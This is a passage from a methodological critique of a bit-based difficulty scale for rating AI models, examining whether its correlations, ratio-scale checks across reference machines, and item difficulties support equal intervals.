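The correlation between difficulty in bits and success was −0.79. Each model's ability was the difficulty at which its fitted logistic curve crosses 50%. For the ten models that Epoch also lists, the correlation between this ability and ECI was +0.76. Both are Spearman correlations, which compare only ranks, so squaring every difficulty would leave them unchanged. They therefore provide no evidence about whether the scale's intervals are equal. Other difficulty measures with different spacing correlate with success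 almost as strongly. For example, the number of characters in each rule's original description gives −0.68.

Hernández-Orallo also reports a Pearson correlation of +0.87 between ability in bits and ECI. Pearson correlation depends on the spacing between scores, but with ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.53 to 0.97. Even a perfect correlation would show only that the two scales have matching intervals, and it is uncertain whether ECI's intervals are equal.

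The claim of a ratio scale rests partly on a comparison of three reference machines. If all three measure the same quantity in different units, the abilities they give should be proportional, like distances in miles and kilometres. The abilities are close to proportional, with Pearson correlations of at least 0.985, and those under the weaker Qwen3-8B are about 1.46 times those under Qwen3-14B. Hernández-Orallo presents this only as an empirical check on whether a ratio scale is possible.

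The check cannot distinguish bits from squared bits. If every ability under one machine is 1.46 times that under another, the squared abilities are also proportional, with a ratio of 2.13. The same is true of any other power, and Luce found the same freedom to choose a power in the multiplicative version of a conjoint scale. Only Levin's theory gives a reason to prefer plain bits.

Item difficulties agree much less well between machines than abilities do. Abilities under Phi-4-reasoning, the third machine, are about the same size as under Qwen3-14B, so the two units should match. Yet one item has a difficulty of 12 bits under Qwen3-14B and 103 under Phi-4-reasoning, while another has 97 and 12, which reverses their order. Much of the disagreement arises because an item's difficulty is only about 10 bits if the machine can continue it without a hint. Among the 28 items that both machines could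 handle, none has a difficulty between 13 and 46 bits under Qwen3-14B.

Another test is whether each added bit of difficulty lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount for every solver. When a model's odds fall from 2:1 to 1:2, its log-odds drop by 1.39 logits, and we can calculate how many bits that takes from Hernández-Orallo's tables. The table compares the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the much weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

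| Reference machine | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 61 bits | 35 bits |
| Qwen3-8B | 88 bits | 71 bits |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 53 bits | 54 bits |

Under Qwen3-14B, one logit corresponds to 44 bits for the stronger model and 25 for the weaker one. If these widths are accurate, the two models differ in discrimination on the bit scale. But under Phi-4-reasoning, the two widths are almost equal. The estimates come from only 32 to 51 items per machine, too few to settle whether the models' discriminations differ.

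Even if each extra bit multiplies search effort by the same factor, no examinee carries out that search. GPT-5.6 Sol has an ability of about 160 bits, which corresponds to $2^{160}$, or roughly $10^{48}$, search steps, but in the test it could use at most 16,000 tokens per attempt. The bits measure the effort of a hypothetical searcher that has only the information built into the reference machine. A better-informed solver can skip most of that effort, and how much it can skip may vary from one item to another, so 20 extra bits need not mean the same amount of extra work for a real solver.

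The bit scale has an advantage over the other scales because it can assign different difficulties to items that no examinee has solved. Under Qwen3-14B, ten items lie above 190 bits, where the fitted curve for GPT-5.6 Sol falls below one third. The hardest is at 380 bits. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of the ten on most of its attempts, but with so few items its true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 56%. For seven of the ten items, none of the six strongest examinees succeeded on most attempts.

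Hernández-Orallo did not test any people, so it is unknown where the human range ends on this scale. The upper part of the scale can rank unsolved items and assign distances between them, but checking whether the step from 300 to 380 bits is as large as the step from 100 to 180 would require solvers that sometimes succeed at 380.
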